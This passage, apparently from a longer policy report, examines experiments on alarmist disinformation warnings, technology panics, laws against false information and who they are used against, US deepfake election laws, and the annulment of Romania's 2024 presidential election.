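| Support for open debate, whether or not opinions rest on proven fact | −0.10 (−0.29 to 0.09) | +0.01 (−0.18 to 0.20) |
| Exempting politicians and news organisations from fact-checks and takedowns | −0.16 (−0.32 to 0.00) | −0.05 (−0.22 to 0.12) |

The questions about speech rules mentioned that restrictions could limit expression. One asked whether the government should restrict false information online even if this limited people's freedom to publish or read. Another asked whether technology companies should be responsible for their users' behaviour even if this led the companies to stop people from voicing opinions.

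The alarmist article's effects were small, and the intervals for speech rules and satisfaction only just exclude zero. With seven outcomes, one such result could easily be due to chance, although Jungherr and Rauchfleisch had predicted both. But participants read only one article, once, and most were already worried. The control group rated the problem 5.6 out of 7, which left little room for a warning to increase concern.

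The article made people slightly more willing to limit speech but did not reduce their overall support for democracy as a system. The questions on democracy included whether it would be good to have experts decide instead of governments, or a strong leader who could ignore elections. The experiment did not ask who should be allowed to vote, but it gives no sign that warnings about disinformation make people want a smaller electorate. The increase it found was in support for a milder kind of restriction.

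The balanced article made people much less afraid, but their support for speech rules did not change. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that alarm may increase demand for protection more easily than reassurance reduces it. If they are right, support for controls could outlast the scare that raised it, which is a good reason to give such controls an end date. This is only a guess so far, because they questioned people just once, right after they read the article.

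### Faith in democracy

The finding on satisfaction with democracy is less secure than the others because later experiments have produced conflicting results. During the 2020 US election, researchers questioned about 670 Americans eight times between September and January. When people came to believe that misinformation was more common, or that it swayed others more, their satisfaction with American democracy usually fell. The link with believing that others were swayed held for liberals and moderates but not for conservatives. Comparing each person's answers over time rules out fixed differences between people as the explanation, but it cannot show which change came first, since someone disappointed with democracy may start to blame misinformation.

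The same team ran an experiment with 2,177 Americans just before the 2022 midterm elections. Four groups saw an infographic that described election misinformation as common or rare, and as persuasive or not, while a control group saw nothing. The two versions that called misinformation common lowered satisfaction with democracy by 0.26 points compared with the control group. The version that called it both rare and unpersuasive lowered satisfaction by 0.38 points, although the researchers had expected it to help. Participants also found this version less credible than the others. They may have resented a message that contradicted what they had heard for years, or any mention of misinformation may make people feel worse about politics.

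In a third experiment, *Too Much Alarmism*, Eberl, Heřmanová and colleagues showed alarmist, balanced or reassuring messages to 2,300 people each in Austria and the Czech Republic. In preliminary results, alarmist messages made people more worried about democracy and more polarised than the other messages did. None of the messages changed satisfaction with democracy.

Alarmist warnings therefore probably do raise fear. Whether they also make people unhappier with democracy may depend on the country, the year and the wording.

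### From a deceptive campaign to a ban on AI

Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, tested a similar reaction to AI. In June 2024 they randomly divided 1,985 Americans into four groups. One group read about campaigns using AI to deceive voters, for example with deepfakes. Another read about campaigns using AI for office work, a third read about campaigns using it to contact voters, and the control group read nothing. Everyone then said whether governments should immediately but temporarily ban the development and use of powerful AI systems.

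In the control group, 29% agreed, compared with 38% of those who had read about deception. With about 500 people in each group, the true difference could plausibly be from 3 to 15 points. People who had read about deception also felt less in control of their own lives, but did not think elections were less fair.

A follow-up study of 4,451 Democrats, Republicans and independents tested whether voters punish a party that deceives them with AI. Respondents disapproved of the deception, even when their own side was responsible, but their opinion of the party did not change. A campaign that uses a deepfake may therefore do almost no damage to its party's standing, while support grows for banning AI, which hospitals and schools also use.

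A pause in AI development is a poorly matched remedy for dishonest campaigning, and a government that wanted broad powers over AI could exploit that mismatch. The experiment shows only that stories about dishonest campaigns can increase the number of people who support a pause. It does not show that those supporters are wrong, since many have reasons unrelated to elections, which the experiment did not examine.

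### The cycle of technology panics

Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, proposes a four-stage cycle to explain why such fears keep returning. She named it after Sisyphus, whom the Greek gods condemned to push a boulder uphill forever.

1. People start to worry about a new technology and blame it for a change in society that already troubles them.
2. Politicians take up the worry, which makes them look protective, and ask scientists for a solution.
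3. Scientists have no general theory of media to build on, so they start again with the questions they asked about the last technology.
4. The answers come too late to guide policy, a newer technology arrives, and attention moves to it.

In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half the children she had studied were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency, and his work helped bring about laws restricting comics. Youth aggression continued, and adults later blamed it on video games.

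Orben writes mostly about children, and applying her cycle to voters takes an extra step because adults have political rights that a worried parent cannot override. But the pattern is recognisable in the warnings about newspapers, radio and television. People also seem to worry less about technologies they know. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* reports that people who have personal experience of a technology are less likely to believe that it corrupts the young.

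The theory could be wrong about AI. It predicts that fear will fade when a newer technology arrives, whether or not anyone has dealt with the harm. Evidence against it would be fear that rose and fell with measured harm, or research that built on earlier work. The second may already be partly happening, because the researchers who measured chatbots' effects on voters borrowed methods and comparisons from studies of political advertising.

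The historical examples are also a biased sample, because they come mostly from fears that faded. Anyone who had dismissed worries about Rwandan radio in 1993 as another technology panic would have been terribly wrong. Orben herself expects that someone will eventually invent a seriously harmful technology, and she worries that a society may depend on it before the evidence is in. She suggests that governments make decisions early, using incomplete evidence, then monitor the results and correct the policy. That advice fits the condition that a restriction should end unless its advocates can renew the case for it.

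### Elite panic in 2024

In Orben's cycle, politicians mostly exploit a fear that the public already has. In *Elite Panic and the Push to Regulate "Misinformation"* (2026), Jacob Mchangama and the legal scholar Jeff Kosseff put more of the blame on leaders. They argue that waves of elite panic drive governments to regulate speech, and that one wave peaked in 2024, when about two billion people could vote. Věra Jourová, then a vice-president of the European Commission, compared deepfakes of politicians to "an atomic bomb", and an unnamed EU official called foreign interference "a silent killer". The Commission sent stern letters to social media companies and prepared for weeks of attacks on the legitimacy of the European Parliament election. According to Mchangama and Kosseff, the predicted disaster did not happen.

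The quotations show that officials used extravagant language, and there was less AI interference in that year's elections than many people had expected. But limited interference is weak evidence that a warning was unjustified, because precautions may have helped to limit it. Comparing elections that had precautions with similar ones that did not would be a better test. Defenders of the warnings can also point to Romania's annulled presidential election, although critics dispute the annulment.

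The word "elite" may also misdescribe who was afraid. In the American experiment, ordinary people who had read no warning rated disinformation as a problem at 5.6 out of 7. Altay and Acerbi think that politicians and journalists increase a worry people already have. If voters were consistently more afraid than their leaders, Mchangama and Kosseff would have to explain why the leaders were to blame.

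Experts remain worried. For *The Verification Crisis* (2026), Loth, Kappes and Pahl surveyed 21 AI researchers, policymakers and others, including a member of the European Commission, in the second half of 2025. All but two put election interference by deepfake video among their three most urgent risks. The sample is tiny and was recruited partly through personal contacts. The respondents preferred technical standards that record where content came from, alongside regulation, to tools that try to detect fakes, and they did not favor the harshest controls.

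Whether a fear is a panic depends on the size of the threat, so critics have to measure the threat before they use the word. Once they have, they no longer need the word to make their case. Without that measurement, calling the fear a panic explains why people might be afraid but not whether they should be. The label can also mislead the critics themselves, since people who complain that alarming headlines have frightened the public usually believe that they themselves are unaffected.

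Sceptics also need to treat small effects consistently. Many dismiss disinformation because a single exposure changes people very little, but the alarmist article also moved people by only about 0.2 on a seven-point scale. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch expect the effects of repeated warnings to add up, just as people who fear disinformation expect the effects of repeated falsehoods to, but nobody has shown that this happens with warnings.

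Mchangama argues more strongly elsewhere that much misinformation comes from the same politicians and governments that want the power to decide what is false. This objection is about who would hold that power, so it applies even if the danger is real. The Cato Institute's *Misleading Panic over Misinformation* adds that powerful institutions have often feared giving ordinary people a greater voice. L'Estrange and Lord Ellenborough expressed this fear openly, but an official who fears deepfakes today may be trying to protect voters from fraud.

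### The case for taking the fear seriously

*Fractured Reality* (Scharfbillig, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2026), a review for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, contains the best argument against the sceptics. Two of its twelve co-authors, Orben and Altay, have criticised exaggerated fears.

They agree with the sceptics on several facts. They estimate that misinformation makes up roughly 1% to 10% of the news and civic content people see online, and 10% to 30% on contentious subjects such as climate and health. They find only limited evidence that generative AI has changed recent elections much.

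Researchers disagree about what to count. A story can mislead without containing a false statement, so counting only false posts misses much of the harm. On Facebook, posts about vaccines that fact-checkers had flagged as false accounted for 0.3% of views of vaccine content. Accurate but misleading posts reached more than a fifth of American users, and researchers estimated that they increased vaccine hesitancy 46 times as much as the flagged posts did.

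Scharfbillig and colleagues also think that people who manipulate information often want to spread distrust and don't need anyone to believe a particular lie. When citizens no longer agree on basic facts, they cannot argue usefully about what to do. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2025) makes a similar argument in response to the Cato Institute, that the danger lies in self-reinforcing belief systems that reject correction. Experimental evidence supports part of this. When researchers moved posts expressing partisan hostility and antidemocratic attitudes lower in people's feeds on X, users' dislike of the other party fell by about as much as it had risen in the United States over three years.

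Some of the other evidence is weaker. Scharfbillig and colleagues list the Rwandan genocide among the cases in which misinformation caused more people to kill, but newer research suggests that radio helped killings to begin without clearly increasing the number of killers. Their larger theory is also hard to test because they describe misinformation as both a cause and a symptom of distrust, and almost any result fits that description. An earlier experiment found that giving Facebook users a chronological feed did not make them less polarised. Scharfbillig and colleagues reply that Facebook had changed the comparison group's feed during the experiment, and that removing an algorithm may not undo its past effects. Both replies are reasonable, but they leave the theory difficult to disprove. There would be good reason to doubt the theory if platforms changed their algorithms for several years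 and trust and agreement on basic facts did not recover at all.

One proposal would have governments work from "minimum viable evidence", testing remedies before the harm is proved to a strict standard and adjusting them as results come in. Human rights law requires more than this before a state limits speech. The looser standard is easier to defend for the proposed remedies, which act mainly on companies. They include letting users choose the algorithm behind their feed, taxing digital advertising and supporting shared projects like Wikipedia. Cutting off advertising money from people who spread falsehoods comes closer to limiting speech.

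None of these remedies limits who may vote, stand for office or organise, and Scharfbillig and colleagues call it a misdiagnosis to blame individuals for being misinformed. Someone can therefore share nearly all their alarm about the information people receive and still reject the idea that the public should have a smaller role in politics.

### What a balanced warning contains

The balanced article in the American experiment kept the alarming studies but added information on how many people disinformation reaches and how much it persuades them. A good warning also covers where false claims come from and who is most exposed to them, because averages can hide a small group that sees a lot of false content. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch point out that political leaders drove the false claims about the 2020 US election, largely through the mass media, so a warning about "online disinformation" would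 have misled readers about the source.

A headline about AI might say that a chatbot can get one voter in ten to switch sides, which the Canadian and Polish experiments roughly support. A balanced account would add that the researchers paid people to take part, that such effects fade, and that very few people will chat with a campaign's bot. To avoid reassuring readers too much, it would also mention that newer models persuade better and that a popular assistant could reach far more voters.

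The infographic that called misinformation rare and harmless was the least credible version and did not improve satisfaction with democracy. The balanced article made Americans much less worried, which is an improvement only if they were too worried before. Accurate warnings will sometimes be frightening, and Jungherr and Rauchfleisch exclude from their argument countries at war, such as Ukraine, and places under sustained foreign pressure, such as Taiwan.

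In Austria and the Czech Republic, the balanced message combined a warning about the threat with advice that individuals could do something about it. Readers became more willing to answer false claims themselves.

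## Laws against false information and whom they are used against

Between 2016 and the end of 2023, the number of countries with a national law against false information online rose from 37 to 102. Chesterman (2025), in *Lawful but Awful*, searched the laws of all 193 UN members and found that the number of such laws rose from 45 to 151 over the same period. Poorer and less free countries tended to legislate first, whether or not many of their people were online. Since 2016, growth has been steepest in the group of Western states, where the number with such a law rose from two to 14. Chesterman studied what the laws say, not how governments use them.

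*The Global Spread of Misinformation Laws* (Bradshaw, Lim and Haque, 2025) used a narrower definition and counted 80 countries that passed or amended such laws between 2010 and 2022. Only Bolivia and Malaysia later repealed theirs. The table shows how many provisions of each kind the paper found. Electoral autocracies hold elections that are not free and fair.

| Type of government | All provisions | Fines | Prison | Administrative rules | Removal or forced correction |
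|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal democracies | 10 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Electoral democracies | 38 | 16 | 16 | 3 | 3 |
| Electoral autocracies | 90 | 32 | 29 | 11 | 18 |
| Closed autocracies | 48 | 16 | 16 | 6 | 10 |

Prison and fines are the most common provisions overall. Autocracies mostly aim them at individuals and journalists, while liberal democracies tend to aim them at social media executives or at people who knowingly interfere in politics for a foreign government.

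Many laws against false information do not define it. CNTI (2024), a research centre on news and technology, found that only 7 of the 32 laws and bills it examined defined "fake" or "false" news. Without a definition, a government can hardly show that a measure addresses a particular harm.

### Whom governments prosecute

Global Partners Digital (2023), a human rights group, analysed 80 cases in which authorities in sub-Saharan Africa acted against someone over alleged disinformation. The targets were journalists or news outlets in 38 cases, activists in 15 and political opponents in seven. Most of the cases came soon after the target had criticised a public figure or a policy. Only 21 ended in a penalty, and in another 16 the authorities held people but never sentenced them.

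Some of the targets had published nothing false. In 2020 Tanzania's regulator suspended a news outlet for 11 months after it shared a US embassy alert that said the government was publishing no Covid-19 figures. In Cameroon the authorities held the journalist Emanuel Matip for 16 months without trial, then released him for lack of evidence. Campaigners compiled this list, and a journalist's arrest is easier to discover than an unknown Facebook user's, so journalists may make up a smaller share of all cases than the list suggests.

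In October 2022, Turkey made it a crime to spread misleading information publicly. By April 2026, prosecutors had brought 114 charges against 83 journalists under the law, according to Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey’s disinformation law used to charge at least 83 journalists since 2022*. Of 54 investigations, 41 ended with no further action. Courts sentenced three journalists to ten months in prison each, and a higher court overturned at least one of those convictions.

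People under investigation can face travel bans, house arrest and regular visits to the police, so they can be punished even if, as a defender of the law could argue, the courts are filtering out weak cases. At least 14 of the journalists had been reporting on the earthquakes of February 2023. Prosecutors charged one reporter over a story about unrest in a prison, and official letters at the trial confirmed that the story was true.

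Repealing such laws would not free most jailed journalists. CNTI reports that 39 of the 363 journalists in prison worldwide in 2022, or 11%, were held on false-news charges. CPJ's *2025 journalist jailings remain stubbornly high; harsh prison conditions pervasive* counts 330 in prison on 1 December 2025, 61% of them on "anti-state" charges such as terrorism. Governments that want to silence a reporter usually have another law available. GIGA (2024) found that prosecutors in South and Southeast Asia often combine false-news charges with more serious ones, including treason.

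Foreign operations rarely end up in court because the people who run them stay abroad. In September 2024, US prosecutors charged two employees of the Russian state broadcaster RT with secretly paying nearly $10 million to a Tennessee company that published American commentators' videos. Neither was in custody. The charges concerned hidden funding and money laundering, so prosecutors did not have to prove that anything in the videos was false.

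### Correction orders in Singapore

Singapore's Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act of 2019 lets any minister order a correction to a statement of fact that the minister considers false, if the minister also considers the order to be in the public interest. The person who posted the statement must then add a notice, usually with a link to a government page, and the original post stays up. Someone who refuses risks a fine of up to S$20,000 or a year in prison.

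A correction order is close to the mildest measure a government can take, since readers see both the original post and the government's correction. It does much worse on the condition that the people who decide should not gain from the decision. Singapore's first order, in November 2019, went to Brad Bowyer, an opposition politician who had questioned the independence of the state's investment funds. In February 2024 a minister ordered the opposition member of parliament Leong Mun Wai to correct posts about welfare payments, and within days Leong resigned as his party's leader.

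A person who objects must first ask the same minister to withdraw the order, and can then appeal to the High Court. The order applies in the meantime. Appeals sometimes succeed, as in 2021, when Singapore's highest court set aside part of an order against an opposition party.

Fact-checking experiments in many countries have found that corrections reduce false beliefs, at least for a while. They do not show that a minister's correction of a critic has the same effect, and some readers will take such a correction as a sign that the critic is right. Independent fact-checkers or a court could issue the same corrections without that problem.

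### European rules for platforms

Germany's 2017 Network Enforcement Act required platforms with more than two million users to remove "manifestly unlawful" posts within 24 hours. The law covered only content that was already illegal, and German courts could review disputes. Russia adopted its own rules the same year, and Pakistan and Turkey later passed comparable laws, as Meese and Tan note. Russia's rules let a government agency decide whether news was false.

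The EU's Digital Services Act, which has since replaced the German law, requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million users in the EU to assess the risks their services create, including risks to elections and civic debate, and to reduce them, for example by changing an algorithm. The European Commission supervises these companies and can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover, which they can challenge in the EU's courts. A platform that removes a user's post must give a reason, and the user can complain to the platform and take the dispute to an independent body.

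The Act does not make false statements illegal. The legal scholar Martin Husovec, whom Meese and Tan cite, argues that the Commission never set out to become a "Ministry of Truth". Critics answer that a company facing a huge fine over a vague risk will remove lawful posts to be safe. The Commission's first fine under the Act does not fit that criticism. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for misleading blue check marks, a poor archive of advertisements and withholding data from researchers, all of which made it harder for outsiders to see what was happening on the platform.

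Meese and Tan think it is too early to judge the effect of the new laws. Researchers may eventually be able to do so using the data that the Act requires platforms to share with them.

In November 2025 the Commission added the European Democracy Shield, a plan rather than a law. It includes a centre where member states can share warnings about foreign interference, a network of fact-checkers and a procedure for responding quickly to large information attacks. Participation in the centre is voluntary, and the plan does not limit who may vote or stand for election.

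### The ban on RT and Sputnik

The EU used its sanctions powers for its harshest measure against disinformation. In March 2022, days after Russia invaded Ukraine, the member states' governments banned RT and its sister outlet Sputnik from broadcasting in the EU. They said Russia was using the outlets to justify the war and destabilise its neighbours. No independent media regulator took part in the decision. RT's French branch sued, and that July the EU's General Court upheld the ban, partly because it was temporary and reversible.

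The case for this ban is relatively strong. The target was a foreign state at war, its control of the outlets was public knowledge, and Europeans kept their right to discuss and quote the material. But the ban lasts until the war ends and Russia stops its propaganda, which was still a distant prospect in 2025.

The economist Marcel Caesmann and colleagues measured the effect of the ban on RT and Sputnik by comparing Twitter users in countries with and without it. Users who had interacted with either outlet posted less pro-Russian content after the ban, but returned to their earlier level within two weeks. Other pro-Russian accounts had become more active and seem to have filled the gap. The study measured what people posted, so it cannot show what they believed, and it did not cover television viewers, who had fewer substitutes.

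### American laws on election deepfakes

By mid-2026, 31 US states had laws on deepfakes in elections (Powers Gardner and Cleland, 2026, *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology*). The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects most political speech, including many lies. When a law targets speech because of its content, judges usually apply "strict scrutiny", which requires the state to show a compelling interest and use the narrowest means to serve it. This test is similar to the proportionality test in human rights law.

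| Law | What it targets | What courts have done |
|---|---|---|
| Texas, 2019 | Fabricated video meant to deceive and to affect an election, within 30 days of the vote | It is still in force, without a challenge like California's |
| Minnesota, 2023, on deepfakes | Realistic fakes made without consent to hurt a candidate or influence the result, within 90 days | An appeal court left it in force in February 2026 without deciding whether it violates free speech |
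| Minnesota, on deceiving voters | Statements a person knows to be false and intends to stop someone voting, within 60 days | An appeal court blocked its use against one group in August 2026 |
| California, AB 2839 | "Materially deceptive" digital content, from 120 days before an election to 60 days after | A federal court struck it down in August 2025 |
| Hawaii, Act 191 | Reckless sharing of deceptive media that could hurt a candidate or change votes | A federal court struck it down in January 2026 |
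| Montana, 2025 | Undisclosed AI material that misrepresents a candidate | A federal court blocked its use against one committee in September 2026 |

California's AB 2839 shows how politicians' own interests can influence such laws. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies, posted a video in which an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice called her a "deepstate puppet". Governor Gavin Newsom, a fellow Democrat, said such a video "should be illegal" and promised to sign a bill within weeks, The Washington Times (2025) reported. The law let almost anyone who received a deceptive post sue over it. Kohls challenged it, and the judge found that it reached far beyond real threats to elections. The *Kohls v. Bonta* page of the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, whose lawyers represented the plaintiffs, quotes the court's criticism that California had jumped "to complete censorship".

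The same judge also struck down a companion law that would have required platforms to remove deepfakes of candidates near an election. He held that it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what users post (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655*, 2025).

Montana's case began with flyers in which a political committee called Accountability in State Government had altered photos of candidates by adding pride flags and preferred pronouns, according to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*. Three candidates complained, and the state's campaign regulator opened an investigation. He later said he would dismiss the complaints, but the judge still found a real threat of enforcement. She accepted that protecting elections is a compelling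 interest but ruled that the law was too broad. *Judge restricts enforcement of Montana law against AI 'deepfakes' in campaign ads* (Ambarian, 2026) describes the law as requiring disclosure, so a court can find even a labelling rule too broad.

A state or local candidate who breaks Minnesota's deepfake law loses any nomination or office and can never be appointed to office, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) explains. The law covers people who "reasonably should know" that an image is fake, so a winning candidate could lose her office for carelessly sharing someone else's video. The appeal court rejected an early challenge on procedural grounds. The law did not apply to one challenger, Kohls, because he had labelled his videos as parody, and a state legislator who joined him had waited 16 months to sue over a law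 she had voted for.

Powers Gardner and Cleland propose a narrower law. It would punish concrete deceptions, such as a false voting date or an impersonated candidate, whether or not the culprit used AI. It would require proof of intent, apply only shortly before a vote, and concentrate on campaigns and paid consultants. They point out that the Biden robocalls broke no special AI rule, yet New Hampshire could charge the consultant under ordinary laws on voter suppression and impersonation. But narrow laws can fail even in a well-known case. A jury acquitted the consultant in June 2025, after his lawyers argued that the national party had not approved the primary and that Biden was not a declared candidate on its ballot.

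Laws against false information can also fail in court. Minnesota's law on deceiving voters has most of the features that Powers Gardner and Cleland recommend. But in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Ellison* (2026), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit ruled that the state could not use it against a group that says people on supervised release after a felony may not vote. State law allows them to vote, but the group believes that the state constitution overrides that law.

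The judges gave several reasons. The state has the contact details of everyone on supervised release and could tell them their rights directly. The law allowed any injured person to sue, which invites lawsuits from political opponents. It also let a court silence a speaker in advance if there was a "reasonable basis" to expect a violation. With only 60 days to go, the election might be over before anyone reviewed the order.

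This reasoning leaves room for a law against false voting dates. People can honestly dispute whether the constitution overrides a statute, but not the date of an election. And when a recorded message goes to unknown numbers the night before a vote, officials have no list of people to call and no time to call them. But the court held that the First Amendment has no special exception for false statements about voting, so a state would have to prove these points each time.

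The deepfake laws do not seem to have reduced the amount of AI content in campaigns, though most of that content was probably legal anyway.

### Internet shutdowns

Access Now, a digital rights group, counted 283 internet shutdowns for any reason in 2023 and 296 in 2024. On 13 January 2026, two days before a general election, Uganda's communications regulator ordered mobile networks to cut off public internet access. It said the shutdown was necessary to stop misinformation, disinformation and electoral fraud. Officials had recently dismissed reports of a planned shutdown as false. President Yoweri Museveni, in power since 1986, won with about 72% of the vote, and access began to return after the election.

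The order failed nearly every condition. The government appoints the regulator, no court reviewed the order before it took effect, and the president was a candidate. A shutdown also stops party agents from sending photos of the results at each polling station, which is one of the best protections against the fraud the regulator mentioned.

Courts elsewhere have ruled against such measures, though too late to help. Nigeria blocked Twitter for seven months, from June 2021 to January 2022, shortly after the company deleted a post by the president. The government's spokesman attributed the ban to misinformation that had led to violence. Later in 2022, a West African regional court held that the ban was unlawful, as Global Partners Digital recounts.

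In 2018 mobs in India killed several people after false rumours circulated on WhatsApp. The company responded by limiting how widely users could forward a message. Chesterman cites a study of India, Brazil and Indonesia which found that such limits slow false stories but do not stop them. The benefit is modest, but the limits burden users very little. Internet shutdowns, by contrast, may make violence worse. The political scientist Jan Rydzak studied protests in India in 2016 and found that violent protest increased during shutdowns, possibly because violence needs less coordination than a peaceful march. The effect on peaceful protest was unclear.

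### Barring candidates and moving polling stations

Brazil has gone further than most democracies in restricting false claims about elections, and defenders of its approach consider it a success. In July 2022 President Jair Bolsonaro summoned foreign ambassadors to his palace and told them, without evidence, that the country's voting machines were unreliable. State television broadcast the speech. Before the run-off that October, the Superior Electoral Court, which both organises elections and judges disputes about them, gave platforms two hours to remove posts it had ruled false. Bolsonaro lost narrowly, and in June 2023 the court voted 5–2 to bar him from office until 2030 for abusing his power.

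Brazil's electoral court had evidence that Bolsonaro had used state resources to spread a specific false claim, which is much stronger evidence than a general fear of disinformation. In January 2023 his supporters stormed the Supreme Court, Congress and the presidential palace, and in 2025 the Supreme Court convicted him of plotting a coup. But the electoral court wrote the takedown rules, enforced them and judged the candidate, and some of its judges also sit on the Supreme Court, which would hear an appeal. The rules' effect on what voters believed is hard to separate from the effects of everything else in the 2022 campaign.

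Moldova restricted voting itself, citing foreign interference. Before its parliamentary election in September 2025, the government accused Russia of buying votes and flooding the country with propaganda. A BBC reporter had gone undercover in a network that paid people to post such propaganda. The election commission opened 12 polling stations for voters from Transnistria, a breakaway region where Russia keeps troops, down from 30 in the 2024 presidential election. It moved several of them shortly before the vote, citing security. Two days before the vote, it removed a pro-Russian party from the ballot.

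About 12,000 people voted at the Transnistrian stations, fewer than half as many as in the 2024 run-off. The pro-European governing party won about 50% of the national vote and kept its majority, in an election that defenders regard as a victory over a real Russian operation. The drop in Transnistrian votes was less than 1% of the national total, so it probably did not decide who won. Opening fewer polling stations cannot stop propaganda, and it made people who had taken no money and believed no lies travel further to vote. Closer policing of vote-buying would have reached the people responsible.

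In the United States, President Trump tried to change voting rules by executive order. A March 2025 order would have made states demand documentary proof of citizenship and reject postal ballots that arrived after election day, but a court permanently blocked its main provisions in June 2026 (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison wins court order striking down Trump executive order*, 2026). A second order told the Postal Service to deliver postal ballots only to people on a list. Another court found it unconstitutional and blocked it for the November 2026 election in the states that had sued (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison wins lawsuit against second Trump executive order on elections*, 2026).

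Both orders concerned citizenship and fraud, not AI, but a convincing fake could supply the evidence such an order lacks. Brennan Center researchers got AI tools to produce a forged memo about millions of ineligible voters, which would have seemed to support this order.

### Restriction in the name of free speech

Since January 2025 the US government has also restricted people who study or fight disinformation, on the grounds that their work amounts to censorship. On his first day in office, Trump signed an order against federal censorship, in which he accused the previous government of pressing platforms to suppress lawful speech. In February the Justice Department disbanded the FBI's task force on foreign influence. In April the State Department closed its office for countering foreign disinformation, and the National Science Foundation began cancelling research grants on misinformation.

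The complaint has some basis. Officials in the previous government urged platforms to remove posts, including some about Covid-19 that were open to legitimate debate. In 2024 the Supreme Court dismissed a lawsuit over this because the plaintiffs could not show that officials had caused the harm they claimed, so it did not decide whether the pressure was legal. A rule against secret government requests to remove posts would have addressed this pressure directly.

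In December 2025 the US State Department barred five Europeans from entering the country, accusing them of pushing American platforms to censor Americans. One was Thierry Breton, the former EU commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act. The others ran organisations that track hate speech or disinformation. One of them, Imran Ahmed, already lived in the United States as a permanent resident. He sued, and a judge temporarily stopped the government from detaining him. The other four had little prospect of appeal because foreigners abroad have few rights to challenge a visa decision.

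The department presented these bans as a defence of free expression, but it was punishing people mainly for what they had published or advocated. Cancelling the grants does a different kind of harm, because they paid for some of the research that could show how much false information changes what people believe. Governments need that evidence before they can justify a restriction, as do critics who want to oppose one.

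## The Romanian election annulled in 2024

On 6 December 2024 Romania's Constitutional Court cancelled a presidential election in which more than nine million people had voted. Romanians abroad were already casting ballots in the second round. Defenders of the decision think it shows that a democracy can protect itself from online manipulation, while critics think it shows how easily judges can use the fear of manipulation to overrule voters. The case is worth testing against all five conditions for a justified restriction because the court cancelled votes already cast and cited the use of AI among its reasons.

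### From the first round to the annulment

Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent, won the first round on 24 November with 22.94% of the vote. Polls had put him at about 3% two weeks earlier. Elena Lasconi, of the liberal party USR, finished second, 2,740 votes ahead of the prime minister, Marcel Ciolacu, and qualified for the run-off.

Two losing candidates asked the Constitutional Court to annul the result. The judges ordered a recount, and on 2 December they confirmed the result and approved the run-off scheduled for 8 December. The court's later annulment was therefore not based on the accuracy of the count.

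The European Court of Human Rights' *Călin Georgescu against Romania* (2025) gives the sequence of events. On 28 November the outgoing president, Klaus Iohannis, called a meeting of the national defence council, which reported cyberattacks on the election and said TikTok had favoured one candidate. On 4 December Iohannis declassified the intelligence notes from that meeting. Two days later Romania's Constitutional Court reopened the matter on its own initiative and unanimously annulled the whole election. It also extended Iohannis's term until a new president could take office.

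### The court's reasons

The judges relied on three findings about one candidate, plainly Georgescu. The best known is that he had used "non-transparent and election code-violating digital technologies, as well as artificial intelligence", as quoted in OSW's *Romania* (2024), an analysis from a Polish research centre. The judges thought this gave him an unfair advantage over the other candidates.

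The other two findings would apply equally to a poster campaign. Videos promoting Georgescu lacked the marks that Romanian law requires on election advertising, so viewers could not tell they were campaign material. Georgescu had also declared that he spent nothing on his campaign. According to Dobrescu's *Annulment of the electoral process for the election of the President* (2025), the judges held that this contradicted the intelligence notes and that everyone knows a campaign costs money.

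These rules are reasonable to enforce because voters cannot find out for themselves who paid for a video. The judges went further and found that "massive disinformation" had violated voters' right to accurate information. That finding is closer to the old argument that the public has been misled and its decision should not count.

### What part AI played

There is little public evidence that AI mattered much in the Romanian election, although the annulment made it a standard example of AI disrupting an election. Neither Dobrescu's summary nor the Strasbourg court's account of the decision mentions any AI-made video, voice or image. The judges may have been thinking partly of TikTok's recommendation algorithm, since they also found that the campaign had misused platforms' algorithms. Such algorithms use AI, but every candidate who campaigns on TikTok uses AI in that sense.

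The operation behind the videos was more conventional. DFRLab's *Rise of unknown Romanian presidential candidate preceded by Telegram and TikTok engagement* (2024) describes a channel on the messaging app Telegram that gave thousands of volunteers instructions and ready-made clips to post on TikTok. The clips came from Georgescu's real public appearances. The channel's owners deleted its earlier content on the day of the annulment, but DFRLab, which investigates online influence campaigns, had already saved much of it.

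Fake accounts did not require generative AI either, because companies have long sold fake followers, likes and comments. Someone may have used a chatbot to vary the comments, as campaigns in Taiwan did that year, but nobody has published evidence of this in Romania. AI-made videos did circulate before the 2025 rerun. *Romanian diaspora targeted by large-scale TikTok operation ahead of presidential runoff* reports that Refute, a London company that sells protection against disinformation, found about 32,500 TikTok videos with slogans for Georgescu or the far-right leader George Simion. Some were AI-generated, and many were copies. A total ban on generative AI in 2024 would probably have changed Georgescu's campaign very little.

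### Evidence of a coordinated operation

In the declassified notes, the intelligence agencies described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became much more active two weeks before the vote. According to the investigative outlet VSquare, each account had its own IP address, so the accounts looked unrelated. The operation also revived 797 dormant accounts. The notes suggested links to Russia, but Romanian officials did not publicly blame any country at the time.

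TikTok first said it had found no covert operation connected with the election and no foreign influence. On 3 December 2024, its executives told members of the European Parliament that the company had removed two small clusters of accounts, according to Bloomberg's *TikTok Removes Covert Network Linked to Romanian Candidate* (2024). The same day, researchers found 48 more accounts that seemed to impersonate Georgescu or use fake engagement, according to Democracy Reporting International's *Skirting the Rules*. TikTok had already removed 41 accounts that the group had reported.

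TikTok later disclosed much larger networks. The table combines figures from TikTok (2024) and bne IntelliNews' *TikTok reports intense fraudulent activity related to elections in Romania*.

| Month of detection or removal | Accounts | What the network did |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 22 | Spread anti-government messages |
| November 2024 | 78 | Promoted Georgescu |
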